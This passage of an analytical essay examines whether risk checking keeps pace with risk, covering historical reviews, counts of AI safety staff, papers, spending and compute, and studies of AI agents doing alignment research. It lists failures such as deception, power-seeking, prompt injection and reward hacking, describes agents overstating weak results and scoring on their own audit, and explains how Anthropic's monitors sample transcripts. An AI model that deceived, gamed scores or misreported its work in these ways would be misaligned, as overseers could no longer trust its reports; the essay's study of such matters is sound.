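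Checking for dangerous asteroids also increased as the risk became more prominent. In 1980 scientists proposed that an impact had killed the dinosaurs, and in 1994 astronomers watched a broken comet hit Jupiter. In 1998 NASA set out to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide within ten years, and it reached that goal in 2011, about three years late. NASA's annual spending on the search rose from about $4 million in 2009 to about $40 million in 2014, and in 2022 a spacecraft deliberately struck a small asteroid and changed its orbit. Congress had also asked NASA to find 90% of those at least 140 metres wide, which could destroy a city or a region, by 2020, but astronomers had found fewer than half by then.

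This case is about as favorable to Sinick's argument as any could be. Nobody profits from making asteroid impacts more likely, so the people checking the risk did not have to persuade developers or compete with them for talent. The effort grew tenfold in five years but still missed its second target by a wide margin.

Mirror life is the most recent of these cases. Amino acids and sugars can exist in two mirror-image forms, and all known life uses mainly one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems, predators and viruses recognise their targets largely by shape, so they might fail to stop it from spreading through people, animals and plants. In December 2024, a group of 38 scientists described this danger in the journal *Science* and published a technical report of about 300 pages. Nobody could make a mirror bacterium at the time, and they thought it would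 take at least another decade. They asked scientists not to create one unless strong evidence showed that it would be safe, and asked funders not to pay for attempts. Some of them had been working towards mirror cells themselves, including Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, who had already dropped her project.

Scientists discussed the question at meetings in Paris in June 2025 and in Manchester that September. They broadly agreed that no one should make a whole mirror organism, but disagreed about which earlier steps to allow. Mirror-image proteins could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Some researchers wanted to stop short of building a mirror-image version of the ribosome, the machinery that makes proteins in a cell. Others thought this limit would block valuable chemistry to prevent a remote danger. By the end of 2025, no binding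 international rule had settled the matter.

The timing of these reviews is especially relevant to Sinick's argument. Brookhaven commissioned its review when RHIC was nearly ready to run. The mirror-life authors wrote theirs without waiting for public alarm, when little would be lost by stopping and no company's income depended on going ahead. It is too early to say whether their restraint will last, since they have not yet had to give up a large reward.

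The table puts the cases side by side.

| Case | Checkers | Independence | Before the dangerous step? | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atmospheric ignition, 1942–46 | Bethe, Konopinski and a few colleagues | None; all worked on the bomb | Calculations yes, LA-602 no | Nothing; the test went ahead |
| RHIC, 1999 | Four for Brookhaven, three at CERN, outside critics later | Low at first, higher among the critics | Reviews yes, most criticism no | Corrected papers, same plan |
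| LHC, 2003 and 2008 | A CERN group, then Giddings and Mangano, with some outside critics | Low; CERN commissioned the work | Yes | Stronger arguments, same plan |
| Recombinant DNA, 1973–75 | Berg's committee, then about 140 people at Asilomar | Low; mostly biologists in the field | Before most experiments | A pause, then rules tied to funding |
| Asteroids, from the 1990s | Small survey teams, with a growing budget | High; nobody gains from an impact | No human step to review | Most of the largest objects found |
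| Mirror life, 2024 | 38 authors | Mixed; some had worked towards mirror cells | Yes, by at least a decade on their estimate | Some gave up their plans; talks on limits |

In these cases, the independence of reviewers is not clearly related to their results. The biologists at Asilomar had a direct interest in the research and still restricted it. Like the scientists who reviewed mirror life, they began before anyone had spent billions of dollars on a machine or needed a weapon to win a war. Starting early may matter more than the number of checkers, but this is tentative because there are so few cases.

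### Why these cases cannot settle the trend

The table can support almost any trend, depending on where one starts. Official reviews seem to become less honest from LA-602 to RHIC, then earlier and braver from RHIC to mirror life. The cases also involve different sciences, different funders and very different levels of danger, so differences between the reviews may have nothing to do with when they were done.

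People also remember these cases because somebody did some checking. If nobody examined a hazard and it turned out to be harmless, there is no report to find. AI Impacts looked for examples of scientists considering whether their work could end the world and found only five, including AI. One that is rarely mentioned in this debate is the risk that messages sent into space could attract hostile aliens, which astronomers have argued over since about 2005. Everyone in the field knew about the problem, and astronomers held conferences in 2010 and 2015, but they never agreed on guidelines and some kept transmitting.

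A list of known reviews can mislead. Suppose scientists started 10 potentially catastrophic projects in the 1940s and reviewed one, then started 100 in the 2000s and reviewed five. A historian who collects reviews would find five times as many from the 2000s and might conclude that science had become more careful, even though the share of projects reviewed had fallen from 10% to 5%. The list would also omit any review that wrongly cleared a project that then killed everyone, because nobody would have survived to record it.

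## Counts of people, papers, money and computing power in AI safety

There is more evidence for AI than for historical cases, where historians can list only the reviews that somebody wrote. People who work on AI safety have repeatedly tried to count themselves, and one frontier developer opened its accounts to investors in 2026. Each count of checkers still has to be compared with a count of builders or with the amount of AI that needs checking.

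### How many people work on AI safety

The most detailed public headcounts come from one analyst, who published estimates in 2022 and September 2025. He counted in full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two people who each work half-time on AI safety count as one.

| | 2022 | 2025 | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | about 300 | about 600 | 26% |
| Non-technical | about 100 | about 500 | 71% |
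| Total | about 400 | about 1,100 | 40% |

Technical staff study AI systems, for example by testing them for dangerous abilities or working out what happens inside them. Non-technical staff work on policy, governance and advocacy.

For the 2025 count, the analyst used an AI research tool to find organisations, then guessed intuitively from their staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications how many people in each worked on safety. He listed 70 technical organisations and 45 non-technical ones. The larger technical entries included the UK's AI Security Institute with 50 people, Anthropic with 40, the testing organisation METR with 31 and Google DeepMind with 30, while OpenAI had 15.

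Readers soon found both undercounts and overcounts. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group the list credited with 10 people, put the real number at about 18. He also pointed out that the total covers only organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations. It leaves out academics who do the same work without the label, as well as most Chinese institutes. A member of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought that perhaps a quarter of the 25 people listed there worked on the risks of very advanced AI. The two counts also cover different kinds of staff, which explains part of the fivefold rise in non-technical staff. In 2022 the analyst dropped two organisations because they had no full-time researchers, but his 2025 list includes campaign groups such as Pause AI, with 20 people, and 50 people at the European AI Office.

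The growth rate for technical safety staff is also uncertain because the analyst changed how he estimated past staff numbers. In 2022 he assumed that each organisation had grown steadily from its founding to its current size. In 2025 he assumed that each had always had its current staff, which gives Google DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010, its founding year. The newer series therefore grows only when somebody founds a new organisation, and leaves out growth within existing ones.

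The older method gave growth of 28% a year in technical staff, and the newer one gives 21%. The newer method gives a lower rate for the last three years. Organisations that already existed in 2022 account for about 400 of the technical staff on the 2025 list, so if none of them had changed size, the field grew from about 400 to 620 people, or roughly 15% a year. The 26% in the table comes from comparing the two published totals, which is also unsatisfactory because the later search found organisations that the earlier one had missed. One reader noticed that the analyst's figure for 2016 had risen from under 50 to over 100 between the two posts. The reader reasoned that if later searches keep finding people whom earlier ones missed, the true current number could be 50% to 100% higher than the published one.

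A wider definition of the field gives a higher count. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems* cites the figure of 1,100 as a possible undercount and estimates that a few thousand people focus on the most important risks from advanced AI. 80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that gives career advice and encourages its readers to take up this work. Its 2022 estimate was about 300 people, with a 90% range from 100 to 1,500. The two estimates do not establish tenfold growth, because the earlier range was so wide and the later estimate comes with no list of organisations.

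To show how small the field is, 80,000 Hours compares it with the Nature Conservancy, a conservation charity with 3,000 to 4,000 employees, and the World Health Organization, with over 8,000. But those organisations do many things besides checking risks, and problems differ in how many people they need. When readers compared his total with the hundreds of thousands of people in British green jobs, the analyst replied that the Apollo programme took about 400,000 people and the law of gravitation took one person. He thought a few thousand talented people could make progress on a major technical problem, and supported this with staff numbers for past projects that he had obtained from a chatbot. A critic answered that having too few people would be much worse than having too many. That is a good argument for hiring when a mistake could be permanent, but neither had a way to determine how many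 people would be enough.

### Checkers and builders

AI safety's share of all skilled work, the denominator in Sinick's original phrase, has clearly risen. The field barely existed in 2010, and even its lowest growth rate, 15% a year, is far faster than the growth of any country's skilled workforce. This is the most secure result from the headcounts. However, it concerns only one risk, and a few hundred extra people could not noticeably change the share of skilled work that goes to checking risks in general.

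The ratio of checkers to builders depends on who counts as a builder. In 2022 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, put the number of people working on AI capabilities above 100,000. The 300 technical safety researchers equal 0.3% of 100,000. The analyst preferred to count only builders who push the state of the art forward, and a participant in a later discussion assumed there were about ten builders for every checker. At that ratio, the field had already reached the 10% that Sinick thought might be enough, but by Todd's estimate it would have had to grow more than thirtyfold.

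The narrower group of builders seems more relevant to catastrophic risk, since a programmer who adds a chatbot to a shopping site does not make AI more capable. But nobody has counted that group, and the ten-to-one figure is a guess.

The trend is no easier to establish. One reader of the 2025 count argued that safety was growing more slowly than capabilities. OpenAI had gone from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000, Anthropic and DeepMind had more than tripled, and the yearly number of machine-learning papers was doubling about every two years. From this the reader inferred that the capability side was growing by 30% to 40% a year. If builders grow by 35% and checkers by 21%, the ratio of checkers to builders falls by about 10% a year:

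1.21 / 1.35 = 0.90.

If the 40% growth figure for all safety staff is right instead, the ratio rises by about 4% a year. Uncertainty about how fast the number of checkers is growing is therefore enough on its own to change whether the ratio rises or falls.

Figures for individual companies are less precise than they look. The analyst's estimate of OpenAI's technical safety staff rose from 10 in 2022 to 15 in 2025, while the company grew from about 300 employees to 3,000, so the safety share fell from roughly 3% to 0.5%. His estimate for DeepMind rose from 10 to 30, about as fast as the company grew. But a single safety team at OpenAI had around 20 members in 2023, more than he estimated for the whole company in either year, and a commenter put DeepMind's safety team at more than 40. Total staff also grows faster than the number of people building AI, because many new employees sell or support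 products.

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to its prospectus, as reported by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The analyst's figure of 40 safety staff, from a year earlier, would be 0.8% of that total. If the safety staff had tripled since then, the share would be 2.3%. A 10% share would require 530 people. The true share could be several times 0.8%, because the analyst was an outsider relying on research papers and team descriptions. Anthropic could resolve this uncertainty by publishing the number of its safety staff.

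### Papers

Publications are easier to count than people. Posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical safety research, and safety papers posted online before peer review together rose from fewer than 20 in 2017 to more than 400 in 2022. That is at least a twentyfold increase in five years. Over five years, a total that doubles every two years grows by a factor of 2^2.5, or about 5.7. On these figures, safety publications per machine-learning paper rose by a factor of at least

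20 / 5.7 = 3.5.

This is the best sign in the data that checkers gained on builders, at least up to 2022. But forum posts grew much faster than papers, and a post can take an afternoon while a paper can take a year, so hours of work probably rose less than twentyfold. The starting point was also so low that a few new research groups could multiply it.

The number of researchers who describe themselves as working on "AI governance" in their Google Scholar profiles rose from 45 in 2022 to over 300 in 2025. A profile tag is easy to add, and some of those people may have studied technology policy for years before the term became fashionable.

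Both measures also leave out risk checking that is never published, even when it is valuable. For example, an engineer might spend a month testing a model and persuade her company to delay its release.

### Money

Anthropic filed a draft prospectus confidentially in June 2026 and a public one on 26 October, as it prepared to sell shares to the public. According to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, the draft gave no figure for spending on safety research, which would have been a direct measurement. Anthropic told investors that the returns on its safety investments were unclear, and that safety research competes with model development for limited computing power, money and skilled researchers.

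About 80 of the draft's 261 pages of main text dealt with risk factors, compared with 48 describing the business. Companies list risk factors in a prospectus to protect themselves from investors who might later sue, and they include ordinary hazards such as losing customers, so the 30% share doesn't measure how much of its attention the company gives to danger. Still, catastrophic risk from AI is now prominent enough to appear in a document for selling shares, which would have been hard to imagine in 2013.

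If each of the 1,100 people in the 2025 count cost $300,000 a year in pay and overheads (an invented figure, for scale), the whole field would have cost $330 million. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026) reports from the draft that Anthropic's operating expenses in 2025 were $12.65 billion, so the field would have cost 2.6% as much as that one company. Computing power and infrastructure made up $7.33 billion of Anthropic's expenses, or 58%. A ratio based on working hours therefore leaves out most of the cost of building AI and an unknown part of the cost of checking it.

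The amount of AI that needs checking is the hardest denominator to measure, and spending on data centres is a rough stand-in. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned 77% more capital spending for 2026 than for 2025. Technical safety staff doubled in three years on the published totals, which is 26% a year because 1.26 × 1.26 × 1.26 = 2. At those two rates, the number of safety staff per dollar changes each year by a factor of

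1.26 / 1.77 = 0.71,

which is a fall of 29%. After three years, each dollar of spending would have about 36% as many checkers as at the start. The other growth rates give different falls.

| Safety staff | Growth a year | Staff per dollar, change a year |
|---|---|---|
| Technical, if existing organisations never grew | 15% | −35% |
| Technical, from the published totals | 26% | −29% |
| All, from the published totals | 40% | −21% |
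| Non-technical, from the published totals | 71% | −3% |

Every version falls, but the comparison is a loose one:

- The staff figures cover 2022 to 2025, and the spending figure is a plan for 2026. Nobody knows yet whether hiring sped up in 2026 as well.
- The four companies also build data centres for email, shopping and other ordinary cloud services. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their capacity from others.
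- Many of the extra chips run copies of the same model, which do not each need a separate study, although misuse and accidents have more chances to occur.
- Checkers use computing power too, so each of them may get more done than in 2022.

The fall is therefore good evidence that human attention to safety is shrinking relative to the size of the AI industry. It is much weaker evidence that each dangerous model gets less scrutiny, because a 77% annual rise in spending does not mean that the number of such models has risen as fast.

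### Computing power

Safety researchers need computing power to train test models, run experiments and search for failures. How a company divides its chips is therefore a second measure of its priorities, alongside how it divides its staff.

Gan calculates from Anthropic's public prospectus that at least 62% of the company's compute spending in 2025, and at least 73% in the first half of 2026, went to uses other than serving paying customers. Those uses include capability research, safety research, the company's own use of its models and people who use them for free. The filing does not separate safety work from the rest, so these percentages do not show how much compute went to safety. Anthropic says it manages compute as a single pool and assesses it "on a total basis rather than by individual workload".

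In a separate post in September 2026, Anthropic estimated that 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development during one week in July went to safety. Within the part of that work driven by AI systems, the share was 12%. Gan notes that the company relied on best-effort labels. The week also may not have been typical. If a large safety experiment ran then, the usual share is lower.

To turn 6% of research compute into a share of all compute, one has to know how much goes to research. An outside estimate that Gan cites puts it at about 60% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025. On that basis, safety gets

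6% × 60% = 3.6%

of the company's compute. The bill for computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 was $8.95 billion, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026), so 3.6% would be about $320 million in six months. That is nearly as much as the invented annual payroll of the entire field. If the estimate is even roughly right, a head count misses a large part of the resources that go into safety research at the richest companies.

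The same bill had been $2.33 billion a year earlier. If safety received a constant share, its compute budget almost quadrupled in twelve months, while the published totals suggest that safety staff grow by a few tens of percent a year. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether the share stayed constant, because the company has published it for only one week.

In 2024 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other scientists called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. A third is more than five times Anthropic's 6%, but their figure covers salaries as well as chips and includes ethical questions unrelated to catastrophe. It is a policy goal and doesn't measure how much danger the money would remove.

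OpenAI made the best-known promise about compute in July 2023, when it pledged 20% of the compute it had secured to date, over four years, to the problem of controlling AI far more capable than people. Because the pledge covered only compute already secured, OpenAI could keep it in full while the share going to safety shrank. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute at the time and set 20 aside. If its total doubled every year, those 20 units would be 10% of the total after one year, 5% after two and 2.5% after three. If it spread the 20 units over the four years, the share would be lower from the start.

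The pledge was for OpenAI's Superalignment team, which had around 20 members in 2023. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024. Jan Leike, one of its two leaders, wrote when he left that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. The pledge is therefore evidence of what OpenAI was willing to announce when the risk became prominent, but poor evidence of how much compute its researchers received.

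Even full figures from the frontier developers would cover only part of the world's AI computing power. At the end of 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI together used around 20% to 30% of it, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. If each used 3.6% of its compute for safety, their combined safety compute would be 0.7% to 1.1% of the world total. Google and Meta owned about another third of the total, though much of that served cloud customers and ordinary products. Safety's share of the three developers' own compute is a more useful figure than its share of the world total, because they train many of the models that worry safety researchers most.

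A voluntary agreement between the White House and six technology companies in September 2026 did little to improve the data. The companies promised internal controls, independent auditors and a board committee to oversee the results. Gan observes that the agreement sets no amount of compute for safety research. An auditor could certify that a company's controls work without finding out how the company divides its chips.

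### Many applicants, few posts

Sinick predicted that capable people would turn to AI risk as it became better known. This could be tested after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, because within months governments and newspapers were discussing the dangers of AI, previously a specialist subject.

One person left a cybersecurity job that autumn with a grant to retrain for safety research. The applicant later said that organisations sending rejections usually mentioned 400 to 700 applications for a single post, and calculated that the chance of getting a job was at best 0.25%, well below Harvard's admission rate.

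That calculation gives the chance per application, which is lower than the chance per person. Suppose 1,000 people want to work in AI safety, 40 jobs are open, and everyone applies for 20 of them. Each job gets 500 applications, so 0.2% of applications succeed, but 4% of the people get a job. The field would still have 25 willing people for each job, far fewer than the 500 applicants each employer sees.

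Also, not everyone who is willing to do the work is able to do it. Some of the 1,000 may have applied after reading one article, and an employer may prefer to leave a post empty rather than hire someone who needs constant help. Meanwhile, organisers of training programmes say that talented people often don't apply because they doubt their ability. They also say that the field needs managers, policy specialists and recruiters as well as researchers. There can be many applicants for research jobs and still too few people who can run a research team.

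Other participants in the discussion said that shortages of mentors and managers made it hard for applicants to get into the work. In the summer of 2022 MATS, a programme in which newcomers do safety research under experienced supervisors, had about six mentors and 31 fellows, or about five fellows for each mentor. At that ratio, 60 mentors can train 300 people at a time, however many apply. Organisations had also been short of managers for years, and each new recruit takes up some of the existing managers' time.

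Philanthropic money was also short, and had fallen as the field became more prominent. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founders had been major donors to AI safety, collapsed the month ChatGPT came out. Several participants thought that most people who wanted a grant for safety research could not get one, especially if their ideas did not fit the plans of the largest remaining funder.

These accounts are anecdotes from a few people, some of them disappointed, but they fit the economics of a public good. They support the first half of Sinick's argument better than the second. Information spread and people came forward, as he expected, but the grants and posts he thought sensible leaders would provide arrived more slowly.

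The ratio of builders to checkers depends partly on where surplus applicants go. One experienced researcher advised most newcomers with technical skills to take an ordinary AI job first, away from the companies trying hardest to build AGI, and move to safety later. He argued that with ten builders for every checker, one more builder changes the balance by about a tenth as much as one more checker, so a year of building would cancel only about 10% of the benefit of a later year of checking.

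The sum works if the extra builder does no more harm than average and does move later. Another participant doubted the second condition, because people tend to adopt the views of those they work with. The participant knew someone who disliked advertising, joined Google, came to like it more without hearing any new argument, and liked it less again after leaving. If many people take the advice and then stay, growing attention to AI risk adds to the number of builders. A count of safety staff would not show this, because these people appear only in the denominator.

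### What counts as safety work

All these measures depend on what people call their work, and that changes as a subject becomes prominent. Suppose 1,000 people did work that reduces the risk of an AI catastrophe in both 2022 and 2025. If 30% of them called it AI safety in 2022 and 60% did in 2025, a count based on the label would double from 300 to 600, even though the number of people doing the work had not changed. Relabelling does not explain all of the actual increase, because organisations such as METR and the AI Security Institute did not exist in 2022. But a count based on how organisations describe themselves cannot separate relabelling from growth in the work itself.

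Some work labeled as safety mainly makes AI more useful, as training on human ratings may have done. Research on a model's internals can help remove a dangerous tendency or improve the product, and the researcher may not know in advance which. Gan tested how much this matters to a regulator who must set a company's safety share before knowing how safety research works. In one set of simulations, not knowing whether safety work also speeds up capability research raised the risk of catastrophe by up to 5.9 percentage points, while not knowing how productive safety work is raised it by almost nothing.

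Other work reduces the danger without using the AI safety label. A security engineer who stops thieves from copying a powerful model is checking risks, and so is a university group that studies "responsible AI" or the reliability of language models. An academic may spend half her time measuring how well a model answers questions and the other half making it refuse dangerous ones. The 2025 count would leave her out, although two people like her do as much safety work as one full-time researcher.

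The errors in these counts do not cancel out in any predictable way. Leaving out people who do safety work without the "AI safety" label makes the totals too low, while growing use of the label makes the growth rate too high. Counting product work as safety makes the totals too high, probably more so at companies than at universities, because companies have more to gain from both the product and the label.

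Better data would not be hard to collect. Some researchers have proposed that companies and independent organisations track how AI researchers divide their time and how much of the research budget is spent on machines rather than people. Time records would come closer to Sinick's "risk checking per hour" than any data now available. Somebody would still have to decide which hours count as risk checking, but if the same people applied the same rule every year, a mistake in the rule would distort the trend less than it distorted each year's figure.

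| Ratio | Period | Direction | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety staff per skilled worker in society | 2010–2025 | Rose | Covers one risk only |
| Safety posts and papers per machine-learning paper | 2017–2022 | Rose, at least 3.5-fold | Many were forum posts; tiny starting point |
| Safety staff per builder | 2022–2025 | Cannot be read | Growth estimates for checkers run from 15% to 40% a year |
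| OpenAI's technical safety staff per employee | 2021–22 to 2025 | Apparently fell, from about 3% to 0.5% | Outsider's guesses; many employees are not builders |
| Technical safety staff per dollar of capital spending at four companies | 2022–25 staff, 2026 spending | Fell, by about 29% a year | Different periods; spending is a poor measure of danger |
| Safety share of Anthropic's research compute | One week in July 2026 | Cannot be read | Single figure of 6%, from best-effort labels |
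| Safety share of OpenAI's compute | From 2023 | Cannot be read | A pledge, with no record of what the team received |

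## Experiments with AI systems that do safety research

When Sinick wrote about risk checking per hour of human capital, people did all the building and checking. By 2026, AI systems were writing code, running experiments and reviewing results for both, so human hours no longer measure how much building or checking gets done.

Suppose a laboratory has 10 checkers and 90 builders. AI then lets each builder do ten times as much work as before and each checker five times as much. The unit of work in the table is what one researcher did in a year before this change.

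| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Checking | 10 | 50 |
| Building | 90 | 900 |
| Checking per human researcher | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Checking as a share of all research | 10% | 5.3% |

Read literally, Sinick's ratio has risen fivefold, while checking's share of all research has nearly halved.

### Safety problems with a score

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested how well AI agents, meaning systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, can do one kind of safety research. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, a model made by Anthropic. They looked for training methods that would correct ten kinds of misbehaviour in small, openly available models:

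- agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs (sycophancy)
- obeying a harmful request in disguise (a jailbreak)
- following instructions hidden in a document (prompt injection)
- seeking power
- deceiving people
- making claims that a source does not support
- letting a person's demographic group influence the answer
- revealing private information
- exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored (reward hacking)
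- hiding uncertainty

Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip and received a score. It was told which benchmarks (standard tests) the small model had to improve on, but never saw the questions. The rules forbade copying good behaviour from a stronger model and disqualified any method that clearly damaged the small model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

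The score for each benchmark was the fraction of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score).

A model that goes from 60% to 90% has closed three quarters of its gap. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares closed. If a method closes 100%, 100% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 70% but the geometric mean is only 46%. If one benchmark doesn't improve, the geometric mean is zero, so an agent could not succeed by neglecting the hardest benchmark.

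Anthropic reports in its summary that the agents closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on an extra benchmark that the agents did not know about. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen et al. also collected 30 ideas from 28 human safety researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. Each researcher had at least a year's experience and up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, which took the agents 6.4 hours on average.

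Anthropic does not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents could try repeatedly. The agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, and because the scores are noisy, it is partly luck. Comparing it with the researchers' average also exaggerates the difference. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and six researchers' methods closed 20% on average, but Anthropic says the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

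An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips for training, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. Running five agents for 48 hours cost about $960, less than the $1,200 a researcher would earn in eight hours. If this kind of work counts as risk checking, the price of one human hour now buys far more of it than before.

In a smaller trial, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version had closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. But Sonnet 5 was working to raise the score on that same audit, so the result may look better than it would on a fresh test.

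### Research questions without a score

Agents did much worse when nobody could give them a score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They gave an agent six days, $3,000 to run the model and further credit for chips, and asked it to write its own paper on each question. The human researchers then graded the agent's papers as they would any submission.

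The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the researchers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. They asked other AI systems for dozens of rounds of reviews, none of which recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

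These agents also ran on Claude Opus 4.8, so a weaker model can't explain the difference between the two studies. Agents in the first study learned within the hour whether an idea had worked, while agents in the second had to judge that for themselves and did it badly. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in nearly all the same ways.

Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew an AI had written what they were reading. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the experiment with newer models, which could do better. For now, their result suggests that AI increases the amount of checking that can be clearly scored much more than the amount that needs judgement.

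Much safety research needs judgement, such as deciding whether a set of experiments shows that a system is safe. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that automated research on such questions may contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. This could happen even if no AI system tries to sabotage the work. Developers would be confident in a system that was not safe, and a count of research hours would include the faulty work as extra checking.

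### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic has published an R&D Automation Index, which measures how far AI has taken over its research. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains the index's scale, which comes from the research group Epoch AI and runs from level 0 (no AI involvement) to level 5 (full autonomy). At level 4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. It at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, and was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

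Anthropic's own models made these ratings, so they were rating work that Claude had helped to do. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work. A rise from under 1% to 26% is too large to be noise alone if the method stayed the same, but the exact figure is less certain.

The published index does not separate safety work from capability work. The only split comes from the July week in which safety received 6% of research compute and 12% of the AI-driven part. Let *a* be the fraction of all research compute that is AI-driven. The fraction of safety compute that is AI-driven is then

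(12% × *a*) / 6% = 2*a*.

Safety compute was therefore twice as likely to be AI-driven as research compute in general. This is mild evidence against the fear that safety work is being automated more slowly than other research. But the difference could also arise if people start the largest capability training runs themselves, since those runs would lower safety's share of the compute that isn't AI-driven.

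### The hours people have for review

People still have to decide whether to trust what AI agents produce. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to use AI to double their output, measured in pull requests (proposed changes to the company's code). The average developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. After allowing for company-wide trends, the paper attributes an increase of about 46% to AI, though developers chose when to start using it.

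The number of proposed changes grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from 19% of changes to 84%.

For every 100 changes in early 2025 there were 310 in April 2026. Checking, measured by the number of changes with a human comment, therefore increased by two thirds, from about 39 to 65, while the number of changes that no human reviewed grew ninefold, from 11 to about 99.

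The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, so there is no sign that quality collapsed. But counting reversals misses slow damage to the code, and most ordinary bugs are found sooner than a subtle mistake in a safety argument would be. The company was unusually keen on AI, so the strain on its reviewers may be greater than elsewhere. However, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic too.

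In a hypothetical example, a laboratory produces 100 research results a month, 10 of which contain a serious error. Its reviewers have 300 hours a month, so they can spend three hours on each result, and they catch 90% of the errors. Then AI triples the output, while the error rate and the reviewers' hours stay the same. The reviewers can either check a third of the results as carefully as before, or spend one hour on each and catch, say, half of the errors.

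| | Results | Errors | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| After, a third checked carefully | 300 | 30 | 9 | 21 |
| After, all checked quickly | 300 | 30 | 15 | 15 |

Output has tripled, but missed errors have risen at least fifteenfold. An automated reviewer could help by checking everything first. If people then carefully checked a random third of the output, the reviewer would have to catch about 95% of the errors to bring the number missed back down to one. The errors it missed would also have to be no harder than usual for people to spot.

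Adding more automated reviewers may help less than one would expect from their number. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals, found that two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same point 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two human reviewers. Most of the criticisms that only an AI raised were correct, so one AI reviewer is a useful addition to a human panel, but a second adds less. As with the physicists' safety arguments, an extra check is worth much more when it can find different mistakes.

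At Anthropic, people already see only a tiny fraction of what the agents do. An automated monitor examines every action before an agent carries it out, and a second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every 1,000, for a closer look. About 50 of those reach a human, so people look at roughly one in every one to two million transcripts. That may be enough if the monitors pick the transcripts that most need human review.

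### The stage that needs the most safety work

Owen Cotton-Barratt's *safety tax* argument is about when the checking has to happen. The tax is the extra effort needed to make a system safe as well as capable, and he expects it to change as AI becomes more capable. Weak systems can't do much damage, so the tax on them is low. It could become low again for extremely capable systems, if earlier AI has already done most of the necessary research. The tax may be highest for systems in between, which are already dangerous but can't yet help much to make their successors safe.

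If he is right, a constant safety share can be more than enough on average and still too small when safety work is most needed. Suppose three stages of equal length and total effort need safety shares of 2%, 30% and 10%. A company that devotes 15% of its effort to safety throughout does more safety work than the three stages require in total, but only half of what the middle stage requires.

The outcome also depends on whether AI speeds up safety or capability research first. Suppose the middle stage needs 60 researcher-years of safety work, and 20 researchers have three years to do it, which is just enough. Faster capability research would shorten the stage, while faster safety research would let each researcher get more done before it ends.

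| Speed of capability research | Speed of safety research | Length of stage | Safety work done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 3 years | 60 years |
| Double | Double | 1.5 years | 60 years |
| Double | 1.3 times normal | 1.5 years | 39 years |
| Normal | Double | 3 years | 120 years |

In the third row, each safety researcher is 30% more productive than before, but the team finishes only 65% of the work. An early lead for safety automation would help even if capability research caught up later, because the safety results would be ready before the dangerous stage began.

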